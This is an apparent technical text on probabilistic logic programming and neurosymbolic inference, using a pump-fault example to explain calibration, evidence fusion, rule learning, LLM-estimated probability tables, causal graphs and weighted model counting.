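The first line is a neural distributional fact, in which a network supplies the parameters of a distribution for each pump. The condition `temp(X) > 90` is a probabilistic comparison formula, which has a probability because it is true for some temperatures and false for others. A formula can also compare random variables with each other. If pump 8 is forecast at 80 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the two forecast errors are independent, pump 7 is hotter with probability Φ(4/5), or 0.79. The two pumps' probabilities of being hot are not enough to calculate this.

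Each possible world now corresponds to a choice of which comparisons are true, and its probability is an integral over the values consistent with that choice. The system handles discrete variables exactly and samples continuous ones. A thousand sampled temperatures would estimate the probability of 0.067 with a standard error of about 0.008. The sampling ignores where the thresholds are, so rare events need many more samples.

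The comparison, like a tree's threshold test, has no useful derivative, so DeepSeaProbLog replaces it during training with the smooth function σ(β(T − 90)), where β is called the coolness. At 88 °C the true value is 0, and the function gives 0.12 when β is 1 and 0.00005 when β is 5. De Smet and colleagues prove that the resulting bias in the gradient approaches zero as β approaches infinity, but acknowledge that a good schedule for raising β is hard to find.

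One test of the language used a Bayesian network that mixes discrete and continuous variables. One neural network classifies cloudiness from a picture, another classifies humidity, and a third predicts temperature from 25 meteorological measurements. Rules derive rain from cloud and humidity, then derive good weather from rain and how the temperature compares with 0 °C and 15 °C. A person enjoys good weather unless depressed, and depression is more likely when it is cloudy. Photographs of unrelated objects from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, stood in for pictures of the sky. Each of the 1,200 training cases gave only a probability for the conclusion, with no labels for cloud, humidity or temperature.

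The cloud and humidity classifiers reached accuracies of 95.24 and 98.96 per cent. The predicted mean temperatures had a mean squared error of 0.18, equivalent to an error of about 0.4 degrees, and the learned standard deviation was off by 0.60. These are good results for a training signal that indicates only which range a temperature falls in. But De Smet and colleagues had calculated the probability labels from the correct concepts and temperatures, and they report that yes-or-no labels were not enough with so little data. A plant's log would provide only yes-or-no labels, because it records whether a pump failed, not its probability of failing.

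A second experiment, with 12,000 training cases, did use yes-or-no labels. In this experiment, a neighbour hears a burglar alarm if they are close enough. The learned probability that the neighbour was within earshot was close to the true value, but the learned distribution of their position did not match the true one. Similarly, a hybrid trained only on the pump's fault labels could learn the right probability of exceeding 90 °C from a wrong temperature distribution. If an engineer then lowered the limit to 88 °C, the hybrid could give a wrong probability.

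### Checking the probability at the threshold

A common way to check forecast distributions is to find the percentile of each real reading within its own forecast. For pump 7, a reading of 90 °C would be at the 93rd percentile. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of the readings should fall in each tenth of the percentile scale.

*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) explains that this check can miss errors at an operational threshold. Suppose half the pumps run cool and half run near 90 °C. Among the cool ones, 2 per cent of readings fall in the top tenth of their forecasts, and among the hot ones 18 per cent do. The pooled figure is 10 per cent, as it should be. But only the hot pumps can trigger the heat rule, and they overheat more often than their forecasts imply.

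We can test this directly by taking all the forecasts that gave a probability near 0.067 and counting how many of the pumps passed 90 °C. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) defines this property, calibration at a threshold, separately from calibration of the whole distribution or of a quantile. Among 1,000 such forecasts we should expect about 67 crossings, give or take 8, so 120 would be clear evidence of an error. Among 100 forecasts, 10 crossings instead of 7 could easily be chance.

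Shahroudi and Kull's PostTail corrects such errors using only the forecast distributions and some held-out readings, so it suits a frozen ensemble. It fits one curve from the forecast probabilities of crossing the threshold to the observed frequencies, and a second that corrects the forecast of how far above the threshold the readings go. A rule that only tests whether the pump is above 90 °C needs just the first curve. If the first curve maps 0.067 to 0.12, the fault probability becomes 0.25. On eight public datasets, PostTail gave better overall calibration at the threshold than the raw forecasts or a correction fitted to the whole distribution, but there were trade-offs on measures of the whole distribution. It also has to be refitted for each new threshold.

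### Classifier scores and base rates

A classifier's output may not be the right probability for the plant, even though it lies between 0 and 1. It must first be calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the cases that score 0.8 are positive. A calibrated score still depends on how common the positive class was in the data.

Suppose a leak detector learned from equal numbers of photographs of leaking and dry pumps, and one pump in ten in the plant leaks. The detector gives a photograph 0.8. In the balanced data the odds of a leak were 1 to 1 before anyone looked at the photograph and 4 to 1 afterwards, so the photograph is four times as probable if the pump leaks as if it doesn't. This factor of 4 is the likelihood ratio. The plant's odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. In general,

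$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where s is the score, π₀ the share of leaks in the training data and π their share in the plant. The first two factors make up the likelihood ratio. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives an equivalent formula for medical classifiers, under the assumption of label shift. For the pumps, this means that the proportion of leaks changes but leaking pumps, and dry ones, go on looking the same. A new camera would break that assumption.

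An engineer can also count the base rate twice. If the training photographs were a random sample from the plant, one in ten showed a leak, and the score of 0.8 already reflects that rate. The likelihood ratio is then 4 × 9 = 36, and the formula returns 0.8. If the engineer instead treats the score as a likelihood ratio of 4 and multiplies it by the plant's odds, the resulting probability is 0.31, which is wrong here. How to use the score therefore depends on the mix of classes in training, so somebody has to record that mix.

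The mix of classes can change a lot between datasets. *Neuro-LENS*, by Murtas, Boeva and Tsiporkova, uses records of more than 23,000 heavy trucks. In the training set, 9.6 per cent of the trucks had a fault, compared with only 2.8 per cent in the test set. Under label shift, a calibrated score of 0.5 in the training set would correspond to 0.21 in the test set.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents one method for estimating an unknown new base rate, and notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. The leak detector also needs calibrating before its output is adjusted for a new base rate. If it returns 0.95 where a calibrated detector would return 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 19 instead of 4, and the adjusted probability is 0.68 instead of 0.31.

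### Entering the score as evidence

When the program or network already has a probability for the concept, the builder has to decide how to combine the two. Suppose a classifier trained on balanced recordings gives pump 7 a score of 0.8 for vibration, and the pump program gives vibration a probability of 0.30. Virtual evidence treats the score as a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability of vibration to 0.63 and the fault probability to 0.36. Jeffrey's rule instead sets the probability of vibration to 0.8, whatever it was before, which makes the fault probability 0.44.

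The results also differ when more evidence arrives. If a technician then finds no fault, the probability of vibration falls from 0.63 to 0.46 under virtual evidence. Under Jeffrey's rule, the result depends on whether the evidence is fixed or not fixed, a distinction that *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024) describes. If it is fixed, the probability stays at 0.8 despite the technician's finding, and if it is not fixed, the probability falls to 0.67. A neural predicate behaves like not-fixed evidence, because the network's output replaces the prior of 0.30 and later evidence can still change it.

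In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) recommend Jeffrey's rule when the predictor's number is already the probability of the concept given everything the predictor took into account. They recommend virtual evidence when the number describes how well each value of the concept explains the observation. They also note that virtual evidence is always consistent with the original model, while Jeffrey's rule may not be. For the pump, we can check consistency by comparing the classifier's average output with the program's figure. If the program puts the share of vibrating pumps at 30 per cent but the classifier's outputs average 0.45 across the plant, the two cannot both be right, and setting the probability to the classifier's output hides the conflict.

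*Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) notes that a zero likelihood makes the corresponding value impossible, so scores of exactly 0 or 1 should be avoided, as in log-odds fusion.

### Predictors that disagree

Suppose that, after adjustment, one leak detector gives a probability of 0.9 that pump 7 is leaking and another gives 0.4, and nobody knows which is more reliable. *dPASP* (Geh, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of the same name in which one selection of facts can have several possible worlds. If one detector reports a leak and the other reports none, the first is right in one world and the second is right in another. The user chooses how to divide the probability between these worlds.

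The maximum-entropy semantics gives each world an equal share. With two detectors, this means averaging their outputs, 0.9 and 0.4, to get 0.65. The credal semantics allows every possible division and gives the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. Both detectors report a leak with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and at least one does with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94, so the probability of a leak ranges from 0.36 to 0.94. These limits assume that the detectors' outputs are independent. If the detectors tend to err together, the true range is narrower, but the average is the same.

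Geh and colleagues compared equal weights with the credal method on 10,000 handwritten digits, using two pre-trained classifiers. Accuracy was 89.73 per cent with equal weights and 89.99 per cent with the credal method, a difference of 26 images. Equal weights did better on three of the ten digits. On images of the digit 9, accuracy was only 46.77 per cent with equal weights and 47.77 per cent with the credal method, so neither method made up for the classifiers' weakness on that digit.

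The experiment doesn't really test caution, although Geh and colleagues call the credal strategy cautious. The strategy chooses the digit with the highest upper probability and ignores the lower limits. This can favour a digit that one classifier strongly supports over one that both moderately support. For a yes-or-no concept such as a leak, the strategy always makes the same choice as averaging. The probability range is more useful for deciding when to send somebody to inspect the pump.

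dPASP also accepts ranges for plain facts. An engineer unsure about wear could write `[0.4, 0.6]::worn`, and the fault probability would run from 0.18 to 0.23. Training under the credal semantics remains an open problem, so for now it is a way to combine finished predictors.

### Calibration and prediction sets in recent hybrids

Adding rules to a predictor does not reliably calibrate it. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compares plain neural networks with hybrids built in Scallop, a system that keeps only the k most probable proofs. It reports the expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins of outputs.

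| Task | Error, plain network | Error, hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five digits | 0.345 | 0.028–0.030 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.127 | 0.161–0.177 |
| Spoken words | 0.047 | 0.053–0.087 |

The hybrids' large calibration advantage on sums came with an even larger advantage in accuracy. They got about 97 per cent of the sums right, while the plain network got only 28 per cent. On the other two tasks the hybrids were less well calibrated than the plain network, including two speech hybrids that were slightly more accurate. These calibration errors cover only the final answers. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) instead measures the calibration of the concept probabilities, which the rules use.

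Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of relying on the predictor's stated probabilities. It first records the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer in each held-out case. With 99 such cases and a target of 90 per cent, it takes the 90th highest of these probabilities as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15, the set for a new case contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. The set will contain the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time on average, provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones. A change in the base rate can therefore break the guarantee.

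*Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) combined conformal prediction with logical knowledge. COCOCO, the method in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), builds one conformal set for the concepts and another for the final label. It then removes every combination of concepts that leads to no label in the set, and every label that no remaining combination supports. If each original set is built to contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time, and the rules are correct and complete, each revised set is guaranteed to contain it at least 80 per cent of the time.

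On a chest X-ray task, DeepProbLog's best combination of symptoms was right 47 per cent of the time. An earlier method that revised only the labels returned 5.3 combinations on average, and these included the right one in 91 per cent of cases. COCOCO returned 2.9 on average and included the right one in 83 per cent of cases. On restaurant reviews, COCOCO left 53 combinations, too many for a person to use. A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets. With at most two labels and five combinations on the X-ray task, the sets contained the right label 91 per cent of the time and the right symptoms 89 per cent of the time.

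For the pump, such sets would help decide which cases to pass to a technician, but they can't replace the probabilities in the program. The set {worn, not worn} shows that the pump's condition is uncertain, but no fault probability can be computed from it. Someone also has to label the concepts in the held-out cases, which means inspecting pumps for wear as well as recording which ones failed.

### How bad inputs show in testing

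Many of these mistakes leave a recognisable pattern in held-out data:

| What the test shows | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The fault probability jumps as the forecast passes 90 °C | Point forecast used as a fact | Add a distribution of errors |
| Pumps pass 90 °C far more often than forecast | Ensemble spread used as the whole error | Use errors from held-out pumps |
| A concept's average output is far from its frequency in the plant | Different mix of classes in training | Adjust the odds |
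| Outputs near 0 and 1 are wrong too often | Overconfidence | Recalibrate on held-out cases |
| New evidence never changes a concept's probability | Fixed evidence | Enter a likelihood ratio |

If there isn't time to check every input, it makes sense to start with the one that affects the answer most. Raising the probability of heat by 0.05 adds 0.043 to the pump's fault probability. The same increase adds 0.023 for vibration and 0.014 for wear.

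Testing only the final fault probability isn't enough, because errors in the inputs can cancel. Suppose the true probability of heat is 0.12 instead of 0.067, and that of wear is 0.35 instead of 0.50. The true fault probability is then 0.212, so the program's 0.207 looks right for the plant as a whole. But among vibrating pumps the program gives 0.53 when the true figure is 0.43, and among the rest it gives 0.067 when the true figure is 0.12. Grouping the test pumps by symptom would reveal both errors. If the inputs are right in every group and the fault probabilities are still wrong, the problem is in the rules or in the assumption that the facts are independent.

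## Writing and testing the rules and the graph

An engineer wrote the pump's two rules from experience. Rules and arrows can also come from published knowledge, data or a language model, and each source tends to produce different errors.

### Experts and published knowledge

Engineers can usually say which conditions lead to a fault, but find it harder to attach probabilities. It helps to ask for counts, such as how many of 100 worn, vibrating pumps would have a fault. Published research can fill some of the gaps. A knowledge graph stores research findings as labelled links, for example that male sex raises the risk of a disease, often with the publication behind each link. The graph may contain cycles and usually has no probability tables, so someone has to convert it into a Bayesian network.

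In *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks*, Nzomo and Moodley (2025) did this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, using hospital records of 2,242 patients, half of whom were later diagnosed with it. Their graph sorts risk factors such as age, smoking and kidney disease into five categories, which determine the risk of the disease. Each category's score is a weighted sum of its factors' risks, and two cut-offs convert that score to low, medium or high. One version takes the risks and weights from the medical literature, and a mixed version estimates them from the patient records. A third network learns both its arrows and its probability tables from the records.

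| Arrows from | Risks and weights from | Accuracy | Cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Literature | 61.0% | 41.3% | 0.74 |
| Literature | Records | 76.0% | 87.0% | 0.80 |
| Records | Records | 78.4% | 83.0% | 0.84 |

The first two networks have the same graph, so the 15-point rise in accuracy came only from better probabilities. AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, rose much less. This suggests that the network with probabilities from the literature ranked patients fairly well but put many true cases below the 0.5 cut-off. The population probably matters too, because sex and diabetes were only weakly associated with the disease in these emergency and intensive-care patients, whereas the literature would suggest a stronger link.

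The network learned entirely from records was the most accurate, but Nzomo and Moodley report that some of its arrows pointed the wrong way, and they call it overfitted to the dataset. However, it did best on held-out patients from the same hospital, and they didn't test any of the networks on patients from elsewhere. Its lead over the mixed network was 11 patients out of about 450, which could be chance.

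A drawback of the tidy graph is that no arrow connects age to hypertension, so when a patient's hypertension status is missing, entering an age of 78 doesn't make hypertension any more likely. The probabilities also need the base-rate adjustment described earlier, because half the patients in the data had the disease. For a 78-year-old woman with hypertension and a history of alcohol misuse, the network gives a 64 per cent probability of the disease. This falls to about 15 per cent if 9 per cent of patients develop the disease, as in the full database.

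Numbers from the literature need checking as well. The paper gives smoking a weight of 0.8 and alcohol misuse a weight of 0.2, on the grounds that heavy drinking has a much stronger effect than smoking. Either the weights or the reason must be reversed. Writing down a reason for each number lets a second person catch such mistakes.

### Learning a tree of rules

*Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (Möller, Norlander and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns rules from labelled examples and a list of candidate tests. A test can be a plain fact, a neural network's prediction about an image, or a rule that uses such predictions. An ordinary decision tree sends each example down one branch, but this method divides it between branches according to probability. A pump that vibrates with probability 0.9 goes 90 per cent down the "yes" branch and 10 per cent down the "no".

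The algorithm, NeuID3, builds the tree from the top:

1. Start with all the examples at one leaf, and store the share of them that are positive.
2. Stop if the tree has reached its maximum depth or no split would improve it.
3. Otherwise, train every neural test to be true for the positive examples at this leaf and false for the negative ones. Examples count in proportion to their probability of reaching the leaf, and the rarer class gets extra weight.
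4. Score all the tests, and split the leaf on the best one.
5. Pass each example to both branches, dropping it from any branch that it reaches with negligible probability.
6. Repeat for each new leaf.

The score in step 4 is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the class. Suppose four pumps vibrate with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two have faults. The "yes" branch receives 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.2 pumps, of which 1.7 are faulty, a share of 0.77. The "no" branch receives 1.8 pumps with 0.3 faulty, a share of 0.17. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 when all examples belong to one class:

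$$\text{gain}=1-\frac{2.2}{4}\,H(0.77)-\frac{1.8}{4}\,H(0.17)=0.28\text{ bits}$$

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A test that separated the faulty pumps from the sound ones with certainty would gain the full bit.

Each leaf then becomes a rule in a DeepProbLog program:

```
0.77 :: d1.
0.17 :: d2.

fault :- vibrating, d1.
fault :- \+ vibrating, d2.
```

Two branches of a tree can never apply at once, so their probabilities can be added. As a tree, the original pump program would have the rules "hot" and "not hot, vibrating and worn", and 0.067 + 0.933 × 0.15 again gives 0.207. The rules are longer, though, because each one has to repeat the conditions on the path to its leaf.

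Möller and colleagues compared the trees with a standard neural network on public datasets whose features they had converted to yes-or-no values. On the ten datasets where learning succeeded, the network averaged 96 per cent accuracy and the trees 94. The gap was larger on one dataset about cars, where the network scored 99 per cent and the trees 86. When they replaced the values with images of handwritten ones and zeros, the trees averaged 91 per cent and the network 57. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 62 per cent, so the network had failed to learn, and a better-designed one might have closed much of the gap.

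How well the trees learn a rule depends heavily on which candidate tests they are given. In another experiment, the trees had to discover a hidden rule about pairs of playing cards, such as that exactly one of them is a face card. They reached an F1 score of 0.94 on this rule when given a test with the right logical form, but only 0.72 with general-purpose neural tests alone. When Möller and colleagues offered unsuitable rules alongside the neural tests, the trees mostly avoided them, using only four. Three of those were in the second layer, where just 50 to 100 examples were left to train on. A builder should therefore print the number of examples behind each rule and be suspicious of the deepest ones.

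Training is slow because step 3 trains all the candidates at every split. Training on one dataset of 322 examples took 118 minutes, compared with 150 seconds for the neural network. Step 3 is not needed when the predictors are frozen, as in the pump program.

### Checklists and boosted relational trees

A checklist is easier to use than a tree. It gives a positive answer if at least T of its M items are true. *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024) presents ProbChecklist, which trains neural networks to supply the items from images, text or sensor readings. During training, it calculates the probability that at least T items are true. For a checklist that requires at least two of the pump's three symptoms, this probability is 0.184.

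That checklist misses pumps that are hot but have no other symptom, because every item counts equally. When used, it also discards probabilities, because an item gets a tick only if its probability exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, pump 7 gets no ticks, so the operator can't tell it from a pump in perfect condition.

ProbChecklist predicted sepsis from tabular patient data with 62.6 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 63.7 per cent of an earlier checklist method. On intensive-care time series, it predicted deaths with 77.6 per cent accuracy but identified only a quarter of the patients who died. The checklist for this task had 20 items and needed about ten ticks, which is long for something meant to be read at a glance. ProbChecklist did better at finding medical abstracts about tumours, identifying 62 per cent of them, while a neural classifier with similar overall accuracy found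 7 per cent.

Boosted relational trees, by contrast, trade readability for flexibility. Their tests can refer to related objects, such as whether any pump feeding this one has a fault. As in other boosted ensembles, each new tree corrects the remaining errors. If the current model gives a faulty pump a 0.5 probability of being faulty, the next tree is fitted to the remaining 0.5. The trees' outputs add up to log-odds, which σ turns into a probability. The result is as hard to read as any large ensemble, so for an operator who needs a reason, it works better as a predictor with a separate explanation.

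### Rules and probabilities drafted by language models

A language model can fill in a probability table when there is no expert and little data. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested this on 80 published networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and business. They gave the models each network's graph and a description of each variable, then asked for every entry in the tables. They treated the published tables as correct, although some may be estimates.

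They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows sharply with overconfidence. If half of all pumps are worn, an estimate of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.02, while an estimate of 0.9 has 0.51. Most models did better than a table that makes every outcome equally likely. Asking about each outcome separately usually worked better than asking for a whole row. A model's internal probabilities for the words "true" and "false" were worse than random numbers, so it is better to ask the model to state its estimate in its answer.

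The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. But a good average can hide serious failures. Nafar and colleagues also used the tables for classification. On one dataset, of votes in the US Congress, GPT-4o's tables alone had an F1 score of 0.24, compared with 0.52 for random guessing and 0.94 for tables learned from the full training data.

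A few records help a lot. Nafar and colleagues treat the language model's estimate q as if it came from α earlier observations, and add the real ones:

$$p=\frac{\alpha q+c}{\alpha+n}$$

Here c of the n records have the outcome in question. Suppose a language model estimates that 90 per cent of vibrating, worn pumps have a fault, and the plant has records of 20 such pumps, 12 of them faulty. With α at 10, the combined estimate is (9 + 12) / 30 = 0.70. Across the 80 networks, combining the models' estimates with three records gave better tables than 30 records alone. With 10,000 records, the data alone gave the best tables. A row with no records keeps the language model's estimate, so it makes sense to mark those rows for an expert to check.

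*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested a different task, drafting rules. Five inexpensive recent models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, translated English text into first-order logic, without probabilities. A theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, then tried to answer a question from the translation. On 182 problems written by experts, translating the whole text at once gave the right answer 77.5 per cent of the time on average. The figure was 71.5 per cent on a set of harder multi-step problems and between 97 and 100 per cent on simple artificial problems.

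Canoğlu and Qara also had the models write out their reasoning and checked each step with the prover. It rejected about 7 per cent of the steps overall and 15 per cent on the expert-written problems. These figures only approximate the error rates, because a bad translation can make a sound step fail or a wrong step pass. The prover rejected only 2.8 per cent of steps that applied a single if-then rule, but more than a fifth of those that compressed several inferences into one or restated a premise in other words. It is therefore safer to ask a language model for pump rules that each make only one inference.

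These tests measure whether a model translates a text faithfully. The quality of rules drafted from a pump manual also depends on whether the manual is correct and complete. Neither study tested whether language models can draw a network's arrows.

### When an arrow means a cause

Different graphs can fit the same data equally well. In a pump, for example, heat might cause wear and wear cause vibration, vibration might cause wear and wear cause heat, or wear might cause both heat and vibration. All three graphs imply that heat and vibration are independent once we know the wear. They can also represent exactly the same probabilities, so we can't tell which graph is right from more records of these three variables.

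Data can reveal the direction of the arrows when two causes share an effect. If heat and vibration each cause faults and are otherwise unrelated, they are independent until we learn that the pump has a fault. Then ruling out one makes the other more likely. No other arrangement of arrows among the three variables implies this.

Wurm and colleagues apply this idea to probabilistic logic programs. An arrow is orientable if it points the same way in every graph that implies the same independencies. They prove that if all of a program's arrows are orientable, any other program with the same distribution must have the same arrows and predict the same effects of interventions. The theorem assumes that both programs have no cycles and use the same variables, so it can't rule out a hidden common cause. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independencies beyond those the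 graph implies.

Faithfulness rules out the reversed pump network from the first section, where heat stays independent of vibration and wear despite the arrows from them. Such exact cancellation is unlikely unless someone arranges it.

But rules that always hold can break faithfulness. Suppose the rules determine whether a pump has a fault from whether it is hot, vibrating and worn, and a fault usually sets off an alarm. Once we know those three conditions, the alarm adds no information about the fault. A learning algorithm that removes arrows between variables that are independent given others could then wrongly delete the arrow from fault to alarm.

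Relations between components can reveal the direction of an arrow in the graph when it is unknown. Suppose one pump feeds two others, and a fault in the first is associated with each of the others running dry. If running dry caused the fault, the data would show the pattern expected of two causes with a shared effect. If the data don't show it, and we assume that the arrow between "fault" and "dry" points the same way for every pump, the fault must be the cause. The assumption fails when influence runs both ways over time, for example if wear causes vibration, which causes more wear. Wurm and colleagues have published a tool that applies these checks to a program.

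A program whose arrows point from cause to effect can predict the effects of interventions. Forcing a statement to be true means deleting every rule that concludes it and adding it as a fact. If somebody deliberately breaks the pump, the two fault rules are deleted and the probability of heat stays at 0.067. If a technician instead finds a fault, the probability of heat rises to 0.067 / 0.207, or 0.32. Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened to a pump that has already failed, need a further step.

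Rückschloß and Weitkämper prove that such predictions are sound for programs without cycles through negation, and they give a counterexample that shows why the condition matters. Anna and Kilian each answer the door if they hear the bell and the other doesn't answer. If Anna answers, one of two children eats the only chocolate bar. Under one standard semantics for such programs, Anna answers with probability 1/2. If one of the children decides not to eat chocolate, the probability falls to 5/12, though the decision can't affect who goes to the door. This happens because the semantics divides probability equally among the possible outcomes, and Anna's answering counted as two outcomes when either child might eat the chocolate. Rückschloß and Weitkämper propose a semantics that first settles who answers the door, which gives 5/12 in both cases.

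### When the facts are not independent

The pump's fault probability of 0.207 assumes that heat is independent of the combination of vibration and wear. Without that assumption,

$$P(\text{fault})=0.067+0.15-P(\text{hot, vibrating and worn})$$

The last term can range from 0 to 0.067. The fault probability is 0.217 if hot pumps never both vibrate and show wear, and 0.150 if they always do. Assuming independence gives an answer close to the top of this range, so the program probably overestimates the risk if bad bearings tend to produce all three symptoms together.

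Records can narrow the range. Assuming independence, about ten of 1,000 pumps would have all three symptoms. If the records show 40, the fault probability is 0.217 − 0.040 = 0.177.

The figure of 0.15 is the product of 0.30 and 0.50, which assumes that vibration and wear are independent. If we know only those two numbers, the share of pumps with both symptoms could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30, and the fault probability anywhere from 0.067 to 0.367. This uncertainty affects the inspection decision only if the plant's threshold for inspecting a pump falls within the second range. If the threshold is 0.40, dependence between the symptoms cannot change the decision. If it is 0.20, the decision depends on the independence assumption, and the engineer should count how often each combination of symptoms occurs or add a shared cause to the rules. Assuming independence can also distort the meanings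 a network learns for its concepts.

### Tests to run before use

**Counting how often each rule applies can help find mistakes.** A rule that never applies to the test records may contain a mistake, or it may cover something rare. A rule that applies to none of 300 records could still apply to 1 per cent of pumps, so it's worth asking an expert before deleting it. Makhija and colleagues automatically remove checklist items that are never true in training, but items that are always true also need checking. Their published sepsis checklist includes an item that is true if the standard deviation of a patient's troponin, a protein measured in blood tests, is at least 0. A standard deviation can't be negative, so if the values are in their original units, the item is true for every patient with this measurement.

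**Search for contradictions.** In first-order logic, contradictory statements allow a prover to derive anything. When Canoğlu and Qara used the prover to settle questions that the language models had left undecided, it gave 52 wrong answers, and 41 of them came from contradictory translations. ProbLog doesn't fail so visibly. If somebody adds a rule that an unworn pump is healthy, the program will accept that a hot, unworn pump is both healthy and faulty. One more rule exposes the problem:

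```
healthy :- \+ worn.
conflict :- fault, healthy.
```

The query `conflict` has probability 0.067 × 0.50, or about 0.034, when it should be 0.

**Vary each probability over its plausible range.** Heat has the steepest effect on the pump's fault probability, but the input that people know least about can matter more. Suppose the engineers settle on these ranges:

| Input | Plausible range | Resulting fault probability |
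|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.05–0.09 | 0.19–0.23 |
| Vibration | 0.25–0.35 | 0.18–0.23 |
| Wear | 0.30–0.70 | 0.15–0.26 |

Here, inspecting a sample of pumps for wear would reduce the uncertainty more than improving the temperature forecast.

**Relearning the graph from resampled data shows which connections are stable.** Each round draws as many records as the original dataset has, allowing repeats, and learns a new graph from them. After 200 rounds, the analyst counts how often each pair of variables is connected and how often the arrow points each way. If wear and vibration are connected in 190 graphs but the arrow points each way about half the time, the association is stable but its direction is unknown. A connection that appears in only 60 graphs should be left out unless an expert can defend it. If the pumps feed one another, the analyst should resample whole groups of connected pumps,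 because individual records aren't independent. Even an arrow that appears in every round can be wrong. If bad bearings cause both heat and vibration but their condition isn't recorded, the learned graphs will keep showing an arrow between heat and vibration.

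## Computing the answer and what it costs

You can check by hand how the pump's fault probability responds to each input. But a plant with 40 such pumps has 120 probabilistic facts and about 10³⁶ possible worlds, too many for any computer to list. Inference systems therefore add up the probabilities of the worlds in groups. Whether useful groups exist depends on the rules, which can determine whether a system answers in milliseconds or fails to answer.

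### From overlapping proofs to separate ones

Adding the probabilities of the pump's two proofs gives 0.217 instead of the correct 0.207, because the sum counts their overlap of 0.010 twice. This error is small, but it grows with the number of proofs. For ten independent proofs with probability 0.15 each, the sum is 1.5, while the probability that at least one holds is 0.80.

The remedy is to make the proofs exclude each other, as the tree version of the pump's rules does by adding "not hot" to the second rule. With hundreds of overlapping proofs, each proof has to exclude all the earlier ones, and the exclusions split into more and more cases. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) equates this disjoint-sum problem with the classic network problem of finding the probability that a route stays open between two points when any link may fail.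 A plant engineer faces the same problem when working out how likely it is that water can still reach a tank.

### Weighted model counting

Fierens and colleagues solve the problem by turning the program into a logical formula. For a fault in pump 7, the steps are:

1. Ground the rules, keeping only the part that the query needs. This leaves two rules and three facts, and the other 39 pumps drop out.
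2. Write the rules as a formula: fault ↔ hot ∨ (vibrating ∧ worn). The double arrow means "if and only if". A plain "if" would allow faults that no rule explains.
3. Require `fault` to be true, and give each fact a weight: 0.067 for "hot", 0.933 for "not hot", and so on. Derived statements such as `fault` get weight 1.
4. Compile the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.
5. Put the weights into the circuit and evaluate it from the bottom up.

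An assignment of truth values that makes the formula true is a model, and its weight is the product of the weights in it. The weighted model count is the total weight of all the models. Here the models are the five worlds with a fault, so the count is 0.207. Dropping the other pumps in the first step has already cut the number of worlds from about 10³⁶ to eight. When a query itself depends on many facts, the saving has to come from the fourth step, which computer scientists call knowledge compilation. The pump's circuit is:

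```
add                      0.207
 |-- hot                 0.067
 |-- multiply            0.140
      |-- not hot        0.933
      |-- vibrating      0.30
      |-- worn           0.50
```

The top node adds the weight of "hot" to the product of the weights of "not hot", "vibrating" and "worn". The addition counts nothing twice because its inputs can never be true together. The multiplication is valid because its inputs share no variables and the facts are independent. A circuit whose additions and multiplications all meet these conditions is in deterministic decomposable negation normal form, or d-DNNF.

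To find the probability that a faulty pump is worn, we multiply the "hot" branch by (worn + not worn), which equals 1, and then set the weight of "not worn" to 0. The circuit now returns 0.0335 + 0.140 = 0.173, the probability of a fault and wear together. Dividing this by 0.207, the probability of a fault, gives 0.84. Fierens and colleagues compute such a probability for every statement with one pass up the circuit and one down. Taking maxima instead of sums finds the most probable state. When the model compares continuous variables, the sums become integrals, and the method is called weighted model integration.

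Rules with cycles need extra care in the second step. Suppose two pumps feed each other, and each runs dry if the other does. An "if and only if" formula allows a state in which each pump is dry only because the other is, but the program's semantics rules this out. Fierens and colleagues add statements to exclude such states, and the formula usually gets longer as the number of loops increases.

### What #P-hard means

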